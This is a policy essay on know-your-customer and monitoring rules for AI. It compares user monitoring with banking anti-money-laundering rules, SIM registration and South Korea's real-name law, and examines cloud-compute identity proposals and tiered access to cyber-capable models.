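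Relying on companies is a problem because they would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, while monitoring hurts their business immediately. Business customers complained when Anthropic began keeping their prompts for 30 days, and a competitor that kept nothing might have won some of them over. Ball's proposed protection from lawsuits would remove one of the companies' existing reasons to be careful, so their caution would depend heavily on how strict the certifiers were.

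The case people cite most readily against voluntary action is a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, recounts that OpenAI's automated systems flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, and months later the attack killed eight people. Because monitoring had already found the user, the case supports rules about reporting but gives little support to a duty to monitor.

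A better argument for government involvement is that companies can't solve some problems alone. When one company bans a user, other companies may not know. De Mello Barreto therefore wants a central reporting system through which developers could warn one another. Companies could set one up themselves, but those with the weakest monitoring would have the least to contribute and could stay out.

### When monitoring would pay for itself

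The premises about harm, reach and cost can be combined in a simple condition. Required monitoring is worth its cost if

p × s × d × H > C

Here *p* is the chance in a given year that covert misusers cause a particular catastrophe if nobody monitors them, *s* is the share of that risk still on monitored services after displacement, and *d* is the chance that monitoring detects the misuse in time to stop it. *H* is the harm in dollars and *C* is the yearly cost. The left-hand side is the average harm that monitoring prevents each year.

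Take some invented figures: a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, with *s* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.3. Then

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.3 × $1 trillion = $150 million a year.

That is 15 cents for each of a billion users. If displacement is worse and *s* is only 0.1, the figure falls to $30 million, or 3 cents each. A company could run some automated checks for that, but would have little left to pay people to investigate the alerts.

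The result depends heavily on unknown numbers. Monitoring is worth $1.5 billion a year if *p* is 1% rather than 0.1%, and $1.5 million if *p* is one in 100,000. The size of the catastrophe matters just as much. At Bostrom's price, freedom tags for eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. Even a perfect system would not be worth that to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe, unless it also saved a great deal on ordinary crime, as Bostrom thinks it might. His argument works only if the disaster is on the scale of his own definition. Losing half of world output for a decade would cost roughly $500 trillion, and monitoring to prevent it would be worth $75 billion a year if the other invented figures stayed the same.

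The formula also counts only one catastrophe and leaves out the thefts and extortion that monitoring might prevent. It treats a plot that monitoring stops as gone for good, although the plotter may try again with an open model. Privacy and political freedom have no obvious price, but leaving them out would make *C* far too low. The terms also affect each other, since more intrusive monitoring may raise *d* while driving more people away, which lowers *s*.

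The value of a law also depends on what companies already do. If their efforts would achieve 0.2 of the 0.3 without it, the law adds only 0.1 and is worth $50 million rather than $150 million.

### Other ways to reduce the danger

One alternative to monitoring users or doing nothing is to limit what a model will do for everyone, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biology questions. This does not require identifying users, but it obstructs vaccine researchers as well as would-be terrorists. Like monitoring, it also does not bind people who use another developer's open model.

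Safer product design works best when ordinary use of a product causes the harm. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make millions of sexualised images of women and children without their consent. xAI could have prevented much of this by changing what Grok would produce, without identifying users. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wants Canada to require risk assessments, published plans for reducing risks and age-appropriate design. It warns that focusing on reporting users would raise privacy concerns and neglect design. Better design would do less to stop a skilled attacker whose requests look like normal work.

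Defences can also come after the model's answer but before the harm. Someone who wants to build a virus from scratch needs DNA, and a company that makes DNA to order can check whether the sequence is dangerous and who is ordering it. Bostrom suggests tightening know-your-customer rules for biotech suppliers and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, instead of letting anybody buy a machine. This would still be monitoring, but of DNA buyers, who are far fewer than chatbot users.

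Screening also works whichever model the buyer used, so its benefit in the formula is not multiplied by *s*. With the same invented figures, a screening rule that stopped 30% of attempts would be worth $300 million a year, twice as much as monitoring, and would keep that value after open models had caught up. Screening has a displacement problem too, because attackers could look for a supplier that does not screen.

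For cyberattacks, the equivalent is faster patching. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the code but had not yet sent users the update. The model succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A shorter delay between publishing a fix and delivering it would have helped, but monitoring closed models would not, because anyone can download GLM 5.3.

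Some defenders also benefit from open models. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach, and Clem Delangue, who runs the company, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Monitoring is worth more where attacking is easier than defending, because a government then has more reason to stop people before they act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that some future weapons may be much easier to build than to defend against, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology. The report adds that AI developed for defence can also help attackers. Against hacking, a government can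 do a lot without reading anyone's conversations, by getting software makers to deliver fixes sooner.

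## Identity rules for banks, phone cards and websites

Know-your-customer rules come from banking. For decades banks have identified their customers, watched for suspicious payments and reported them to the state, leaving a long record of what these duties achieve and cost. Governments have also tried identity checks on phone cards and websites, which are more like AI models than bank accounts are because people use them to communicate.

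### From opening an account to a report

A federal rule requires American banks to obtain a customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number before opening an account (*Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of its regulations). The bank must then verify these details within a reasonable time, for example by looking at a passport or driving licence, or by comparing them with a credit agency's file. It needs only a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It must also check whether the customer appears on government lists of suspected terrorists, and keep the customer's details for five years after the account closes.

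If the customer is a company, the bank has to identify the people who own and control it. *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which runs the system, tells banks to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of the company and one person who controls it. If five partners each owned 20%, none would reach the threshold, so the bank would have to identify only the person in control.

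The United States relaxed its rules on identifying company owners in 2026. Since February, banks have not had to repeat the ownership check each time a company opens another account. FinCEN considers this change unlikely to undermine the system, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government. In August, FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from a separate duty to report their owners to the government (law firm Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). Banks had hoped to use the database of those reports in their own checks, according to Sanneh's *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (2026).

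The bank also has to understand what the account is for and judge how risky the customer is. A restaurant that deposits $4,000 in cash every Monday looks normal, but a translator who did the same would not. Software flags transactions that don't fit the customer's profile, and staff review them.

Some alerts become suspicious activity reports. The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to file one if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank suspects, or has reason to suspect, that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. It must also report a payment that has no apparent lawful purpose, or is unusual for the customer, if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. The bank normally has 30 days to send the report to FinCEN. It may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from lawsuits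 for making one. Police can get the supporting documents on request, without a warrant.

Banks must also file a currency transaction report whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, even if nothing about them seems suspicious.

### How the duties grew

The American rules began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. It required banks to report large cash transactions, identify the people making them and keep records, according to FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 1974. A 1986 law made money laundering, which means making the proceeds of crime look legal, a federal crime. It also banned customers from splitting a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid a report. FinCEN dates the duty to report suspicious activity to a 1992 law, which Congress passed because investigators wanted more information.

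The full identity check came last, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act strengthened customer identification and extended anti-money-laundering programmes to all financial institutions. FFIEC's *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering Examination Manual*, a guide for bank inspectors, applies the identification duty to accounts opened after 1 October 2003.

Many other countries have similar rules because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989. *Deep Impact?*, by the British security think tank RUSI, calls FATF the international standard setter and dates its first 40 recommendations to 1990. Governments put the recommendations into national law, and FATF evaluates their compliance. South Sudan has had trouble obtaining international finance because it cannot comply with the recommendations, according to Global Anticorruption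 Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025).

### What investigators do with the reports

American institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Officials searched the database more than 63 million times.

The most informative figures on the results come from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The main subject appeared in at least one report in 88.6% of the cases they opened that year, but only 11.7% of their cases began with a report. The reports seem to help investigators much more with existing suspects than with finding new ones.

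In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) argues that police could get a warrant for the bank's records instead of searching the database. This is a serious objection, but police need to know which bank to ask before they can get a warrant, and they can learn that from the database. The comparison in the title is less fair, because 275 is an estimate of how many IRS investigations began with a suspicious activity report, and 464 agencies can search the database. The FBI alone arrested 5,957 people with some link to the reports in the same year, though FinCEN does not reveal how many of those arrests depended on the reports.

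*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. One reason so few are opened is that the $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed since 1972. Had it risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports.

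Suspicious activity reports do little better on the available figures. In 2017, 19 large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, according to *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by their lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute. At banks that kept count, a median of 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that share held across all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. These figures probably understate the reports' value, because an officer can use a report without contacting the bank.

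Better numbers are hard to find because few agencies collect them. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether banks' reports were useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks what to send. FinCEN surveys its users instead, and 91% of those who answered in 2025 found the data valuable. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) warns that only 2 to 10% of users answered the surveys from 2018 to 2022. Users who find the data useless may be less likely to respond, so the surveys may overstate its value.

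### How much criminal money the rules stop

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) gives the best-known estimate of how well anti-money-laundering policy works, and calls it possibly the least effective policy in the world. According to its main figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, or 0.1%, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

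Nobody knows the true amount of criminal money, so the percentage is rough. Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* puts the share recovered at less than 5%, which is consistent with Pol's figure but also with a rate dozens of times higher. Pol's measure also ignores deterrence. If the rules kept every criminal away from the banks, authorities would intercept nothing there, and the policy would look like a total failure.

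That defence is weaker because nobody has found the deterrence. Nazzari and Reuter reviewed the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025) and found no evidence that laundering is declining or has become harder or more expensive. They did find that the system helps police to pursue criminal enterprises. One of their explanations for the failure, reported in Sharman's *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime* (2025), is that many drug dealers are paid in cash and spend it on supplies and living expenses, so they may not need a bank.

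FATF's vice-president rejected this verdict at the conference, calling the system a work in progress. Another objection was that nobody can observe a world without the rules, where laundering might be much worse. This is fair, but it applies equally to claims that the rules work. Judge and Kashyap's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) also finds that effectiveness is hard to measure, but concludes that the system is expensive and "seems far from effective".

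Differences between countries offer a partial substitute for a world without the rules. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, compared the reports filed in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with convictions over the following years. At first the relationship looked like this:

convictions = *a* × reports^*b*, with *b* between 0 and 1

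Here *a* is a constant, and each extra report adds fewer convictions than the one before. If *b* were 0.5, a country would need four times as many reports to double its convictions. But reports and convictions could both be rising over time for unrelated reasons. When the researchers compared each country with itself over time and allowed for a common trend, they no longer found a statistically significant relationship. The reports might still have an effect that the patchy data don't show, or help to convict people of other crimes. Even so, the result is awkward for FATF, whose evaluations use the number of reports as a measure of success.

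### Reporting too much and dropping customers

Banks have good reason to file reports that they expect nobody to need. A bank that misses a launderer may be fined heavily. TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay $3 billion for letting criminals move money through its accounts. Banks face no such fine for reporting an innocent customer, who will probably never find out. Jensen and colleagues describe an economic model by Takáts in which large fines lead banks to "cry wolf", filing so many weak reports that the authorities struggle to find the good ones. Bank staff call the weak ones "defensive reports".

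The pattern is not inevitable. In a comparison of two countries that Jensen and colleagues cite, the United States moved to a system based on banks' own assessment of risk and got more reports but fewer laundering convictions, while the Netherlands got fewer reports and more convictions. The researchers credit the more cooperative relationship between Dutch banks and regulators. In 2026, American regulators proposed focusing on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated technical ones, which might make banks less worried about missing a single case.

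The Bank Policy Institute puts the average time to file a suspicious activity report at 21.41 hours, while FinCEN estimates 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. At 11 banks that GAO studied, verifying customers accounted for 29% of compliance costs on average, and reporting for 28%. Anthony cites an industry estimate that compliance costs all financial institutions a total of $59 billion a year.

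A bank can avoid much of this expense by refusing the customer. One investigation may cost more than the bank will ever earn from a small account. Under FATF's standards, banks were supposed to judge customers individually, but they could also be fined for keeping any who proved too risky. According to Sharman, banks tended to respond by cutting off whole classes of customers, such as businesses that send money abroad for migrants.

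These decisions can badly harm individuals. Maryland Today describes Alida, a retiree and identity theft victim whose bank closed her account after somebody deposited a suspicious $10,000 cheque in her name. She could not receive her social security payments, no other bank in Maryland would take her, and she needed a lawyer and 16 months to clear her name. The bank never explained its actions. Regulators clarified in September 2026 that a bank may tell customers it has closed or restricted an account over suspected fraud, provided it doesn't reveal that it filed a report.

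### Phone cards

More than 150 countries require people to identify themselves when they buy a prepaid SIM card, usually to help police trace kidnappers, extortionists and terrorists. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reviewed experience across countries and found no empirical evidence that registration in itself reduces crime. Its members have to carry out the checks, so it has an interest in that finding. The effect on crime is also difficult to measure, because a government may introduce registration when crime is already rising.

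Mexico introduced a phone card registry in 2009 and repealed it about three years later. According to the GSMA, extortion calls rose by 40% and kidnappings by 8% between 2009 and 2010. The registry may not have caused these increases, and crime might have risen even faster without it. An extortionist could still use a stolen phone or a card registered to somebody else, and the registry would then lead police to the wrong person. In 2022, Mexico's Supreme Court struck down a second registry, which would have held biometric data. The country began compulsory registration again in January 2026.

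### South Korea's real-name rule

In 2007 South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments, usually through their national registration numbers. Users could still post under a nickname, but the website's operator knew who they were and the authorities could find out. The government hoped this would discourage abuse and defamation.

The law seems to have done little to discourage malicious comments. The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that they fell from 13.9% of comments to 13.0% in the year after the law took effect. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the law caused even that small change.

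The law gave websites a reason to collect valuable personal data. In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included national registration numbers, which are much harder to replace than passwords.

Some users also avoided the rule. When the government extended it to YouTube in 2009, Google disabled comments and uploads for accounts set to South Korea, but users could get around this by choosing another country. In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down. The court found no meaningful fall in illegal posts, noted that users had moved to foreign sites, and held that the uncertain benefit did not justify the restriction on speech.

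### What carries over to AI

An AI provider that checks a reseller's passport but not the identities of the reseller's customers is like a bank that knows a company's name but not who owns it. Stolen API keys create the same problem as stolen phones, since the person using them is not the person registered.

If a government fined AI companies for missing dangerous users but not for reporting harmless ones, the companies would probably have the same incentive as banks to report almost anybody. They might also drop users who are expensive to check, such as a small foreign laboratory with unusual but legitimate questions about viruses.

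A payment is much easier to judge than a prompt. It has an amount, a sender and a recipient, so a computer can apply the $10,000 reporting rule without knowing why anyone moved the money. Regulators can also predict the effect of changing the rule. Doubling the dollar thresholds would have reduced cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018, according to FinCEN figures that GAO published. The nearest equivalent in AI is a large order of computing power, which is why *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* could borrow directly from banking.

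Unlike a bank transaction, a prompt has no amount to measure, so the provider has to guess its purpose. Checking whether a request is out of character doesn't help much either, because people often use chatbots to ask about things they don't normally deal with. A translator who deposits $4,000 in cash every week is doing something odd, but one who asks about nerve agents may be translating a medical report or may have just watched a film.

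Wrong guesses would also expose more private information than they do in banking. A bank statement may suggest that someone is ill or having an affair, but de Mello Barreto points out that conversations with an AI model can reveal intimate thoughts and relationships directly. A breach like South Korea's would be worse if conversations were stolen along with the identities.

Finally, banks' reports have mostly helped investigators who already had a suspect. Reports like these would help against an extortionist, because an arrest after the first victim can prevent a second. They would help much less against someone planning to release a pathogen, because the police would need to find that person before there was a crime to investigate.

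## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

The first detailed proposals for know-your-customer rules in AI dealt with large orders of computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Building a data centre is expensive, so many developers rent the chips from a cloud company, and only a few cloud companies have enough of them. A government that wants to know who is training powerful models can start by asking those companies.

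The proposals were also meant to close a gap in American export law. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore still rent access to them through the cloud.

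### Egan and Heim's scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a 2023 paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, describes how a know-your-customer rule for cloud computing could work. Egan and Heim credit Microsoft with suggesting the idea earlier. Their scheme would apply to customers whose projects pass a compute threshold, measured in total computing operations. They proposed initially setting the threshold at the level used to train the best models of the time, such as GPT-4. Only a handful of projects had reached that level. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so businesses working at that scale could afford the paperwork.

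A compute provider can estimate the total mostly from its own bills:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed used × seconds

A customer who rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40% of that speed would perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, the customer would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the New York and California laws, after about 145 days. The provider would know how many chips the customer rented and for how long, but would have to guess the share of the speed used.

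Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which in this example would come on about day 72 and day 116. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few surprises, because customers spending tens of millions of dollars on computing usually have to negotiate with a sales team first.

The checks resemble a bank's but go further. The provider would collect the company's registration documents and the names of its directors and board members. It would also record the date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of key staff and owners. It would ask what the computing was for, then monitor whether the customer's usage matched the answer. A mismatch might be a customer who claimed to be running a finished model but appeared to be training a new one.

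The provider would keep most of this information and report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. The profile might include companies that are on a sanctions list, have strong links to a country of concern, or have unexplained funding. A request for far more computing than today's best models need could also count.

Egan and Heim proposed letting officials order a provider to stop serving a customer who broke the rules. They also wanted the government to bar companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions, from renting computing power above the threshold without a licence. But they opposed cutting off China altogether, as a bill introduced in July 2023 would have done. A ban might push Chinese companies to build up their own computing capacity. A provider can also switch off a rented chip at any time,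 whereas nobody can recall an exported one.

A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting the work among providers. The customer in the example might train for 36 days at each of four providers, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would see only a quarter of the threshold, too little to trigger the first warning. Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, but competition law may restrict what rivals can tell one another. Egan and Heim suggest cryptographic methods that reveal only the names two lists have in common. These would not help if the customer used a different shell company with each provider.

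*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim, Egan and six co-authors, proposes a larger role for compute providers. They would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell them, and enforce the rules. A provider might check whether a developer had reported a training run as the law required, or refuse to run a model that lacked a licence. The paper compares providers to airlines, which verify passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding to people who break the rules.

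The paper also recommends identifying American customers above the threshold, since a dangerous model could just as well come from inside the country. The scheme would cover companies that train on their own chips too. Otherwise a firm like Google, which owns its data centres, could avoid it by not renting computing power.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

By then the US government had proposed its own rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January. The rule was based on orders from two presidents. Donald Trump's order of 19 January 2021 addressed foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators catch up. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 added the training of large AI models and also covered foreign resellers.

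The rule was originally aimed at hackers, so its identity checks had no compute threshold. They covered "infrastructure as a service", which means rented computing on which customers can run software they choose, including free trials. A foreign student trying out one small server would have needed a check, just like a company renting 20,000 chips.

Each provider would have had to run a customer identification programme. The provider would have collected every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and worked out whether the customer was foreign. If the customer was a company, the provider would have done the same for anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. It would then have had to verify the identity of anyone foreign well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were, the standard that banks use. BIS left out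 national identity numbers, which it considered too burdensome to verify. Providers would have kept the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

Americans would not have needed verification, so a foreign hacker would have had a reason to pose as American. BIS seems to have seen the problem, because it asked the public whether the data would let providers distinguish foreign customers from others.

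The proposal made American providers responsible for their resellers. A provider could do business only with foreign resellers that ran a similar identification programme, and it had to drop a reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller was not doing so. If resellers ran their programmes honestly, this would have identified customers that a check on the reseller alone misses.

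The AI part of the rule required a provider to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security within 15 days of knowing that a deal with a foreign customer could lead to the training of a large model with abilities useful in cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included being aware of a high probability, and a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. In one of the bureau's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one by giving it computing credits. The investor must file a report if it has reason to believe that the credits will pay for training such a model.

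The report would have contained:

- the customer's name, owners, address, contact details, IP addresses and means of payment, such as a credit card number;
- the estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates, and the type of chip;
- how the customer protects the finished model, and any serious security breaches in the past four years.

Filing a report would not have stopped the training, and the customer would not have needed permission. BIS could have asked for more information. It left the exact size of a "large" model to a later notice.

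The Commerce Secretary would have had two "special measures" for banning or restricting accounts. One applied to a particular foreign person with a pattern of malicious use, and the other to customers in a country where a significant number of people used American cloud services for attacks or resold them to attackers. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, and a measure would have lapsed after a year unless BIS renewed it. Because a hacker can replace a server in minutes, measures this slow would have worked better against resellers.

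A provider could avoid the identity checks by running an approved programme to detect and deter abuse. In deciding whether to approve it, BIS would consider how far the provider voluntarily helped police investigations. Companies might have welcomed the exemption, but it was not clearly better for their customers, who could have avoided a passport check but had their activity monitored more closely.

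### What companies and governments objected to

BIS estimated that checking a new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. Across the industry, that came to between $78,000 and $71.5 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or, with resellers, more than 1,800. Even the high estimate assumes only 1,000 new accounts per company each year, which seems very low for Amazon or Microsoft.

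Companies had other objections besides cost. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" that the rule would harm a wide range of businesses, the privacy of internet users and national security. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology think tank ITIF shared the government's aim but thought the proposed measures would be ineffective. BIS had received 21 comments on an early outline of the rule in 2021. Some commenters said identity checks would be ineffective because skilled hackers know how to get past them, and others expected foreign customers to move to foreign cloud companies.

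Many of the 2021 commenters supported broad record-keeping, and some opposed any exemptions, arguing that these would leave gaps for attackers.

The AI definition was also very broad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that it could cover every sufficiently large model. A model that can write and reason well can usually help with hacking too, so a foreign university training a large model to translate medical records might have had to appear in a report about cyberattacks.

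The rule raised privacy concerns because it would have required providers to collect personal details from every customer, including Americans, to identify the foreign ones. Several commenters raised European data protection law, and some feared that the rule would disrupt international talks on cross-border data transfers. BIS replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. That may be legally correct, but foreign governments could still dislike having their citizens' details available to the US government. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that such worries could make it harder for American companies to sell cloud services abroad, including to public bodies.

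### What became of the rules

The 2024 proposal appears never to have taken effect. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the training reports and the reseller checks. Trump's own 2021 order still supported identity checks on foreign customers. By June 2026, two members of Congress were proposing a much weaker measure. Their Cloud Security Act would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

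Export controls went through several more versions. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also placed controls on the parameters of the most advanced closed models. Some chip buyers would have had to promise not to transfer the chips outside the United States and 18 partner countries and territories. According to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra, renting out access to the chips would have broken this promise.

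Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. That month it also issued guidance on the warning signs that a cloud customer might be using American chips on behalf of a prohibited Chinese user. Such guidance helps companies that want to comply, but it does not require them to check every customer. The administration withdrew a later draft rule in March 2026.

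The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a binding rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 19 November 2026. It formally abolished the Diffusion Rule and restricted the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on buying chips.

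The new rule requires a licence if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they are networked to work as one. The units measure the chips' combined speed. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip when it came out in 2022, is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model, and to those who only want to run one. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

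Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. For instance, a data centre in Malaysia must find out whether a customer registered in Singapore belongs to a Chinese group. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The public can comment until 19 January, so the details may still change.

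This check on cloud customers concerns where a company has its headquarters, whereas the 2024 proposal would have required identifying each foreign customer. It also concerns chips sent abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia. Wiley observes that BIS has narrowed, but not abandoned, its old position that cloud access is not an export.

Congress may go further. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of Nvidia. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes growing anger at Nvidia in both parties.

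### A large customer and an ordinary user

Suppose a Chinese AI company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore to rent 20,000 chips from an American cloud provider and train a new model. The provider would notice an order that large. Under the 2024 proposal, it would have had to identify the Chinese owner and report the training run within 15 days of learning about it. If the chips were in Malaysia, their supplier would now need a licence. Either rule could alert the government months before anyone could use the model, but neither would reveal what the company planned to do with the model.

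Suppose a man in Lyon pays $20 a month for an American chatbot. Over three weeks he asks it several hundred questions about growing a dangerous virus, each harmless by itself. The AI company rents its chips from a compute provider, which has identified the AI company as its customer. The man's questions add almost nothing to the data centre's workload. The 2024 proposal would not have required the AI company to verify his identity either, because a chatbot subscription does not let him run software of his choice on the company's machines.

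The proposal would have applied to him if he had rented a server and run an open-weight model on it. As a foreigner, he would have had to prove his identity, and the provider would have kept the record for two years, which could have helped the police trace him after an attack. Until then, he would have looked like any other customer with a small server, and nobody would have had to file a report because he was not training a large model.

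## Identity checks and tiered access for users of AI models

The cloud rules would not cover the man in Lyon, but a know-your-customer rule for users of AI models could. Whoever writes such a rule must first decide whether to check everyone who opens an account, only people whose accounts look suspicious, or only people who want abilities that the company withholds from the public (tiered access). The writer must also decide what counts as proof, who keeps it and for how long, what people lose if they fail the check, and how they can challenge the result.

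How much harm mistaken rejections do depends largely on whom a company checks. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 1% of honest people. If a company with a billion users checked all of them at sign-up, it would shut out 10 million. If it checked only 100,000 applicants for a special tier, it would reject 1,000 honest people, who could still use the ordinary model.

China requires identity checks for all users of AI models. The leading American companies set their own rules and mostly check users whose activity has been flagged or who request access to more than the standard model.

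### OpenAI's tiers for security work

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer who wants to fix the flaws or a thief who wants to exploit them. Refusing all such requests would obstruct defenders, so OpenAI decided to ask who was making them.

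The February programme relied on an automated identity check. In April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

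In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider cybersecurity initiative that included the programme, and in August it introduced the current tiers, Blue and Red. By September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reported thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. These figures exclude the people OpenAI turned away, so they can't show how strict the checks are.

Governments can also apply for access. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks applicants whether they are a government entity or work on behalf of one. In September, OpenAI offered the Ukrainian government access for defending hospitals, power supplies and other civilian infrastructure.

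An individual applying for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid account. The applicant must also buy a hardware security key, a small device that proves its holder is the one logging in, and give up signing in with a password. After these steps, OpenAI checks the applicant's government identity document. OpenAI warns that neither meeting all these requirements nor having a commercial contract guarantees approval.

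With Blue access, several models refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, but GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, keeps its standard safeguards. Red access loosens Astra's safeguards and adds specialised cyber models, but individuals cannot apply for it. The most restricted of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires additional approval and accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

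### Anthropic's tiers

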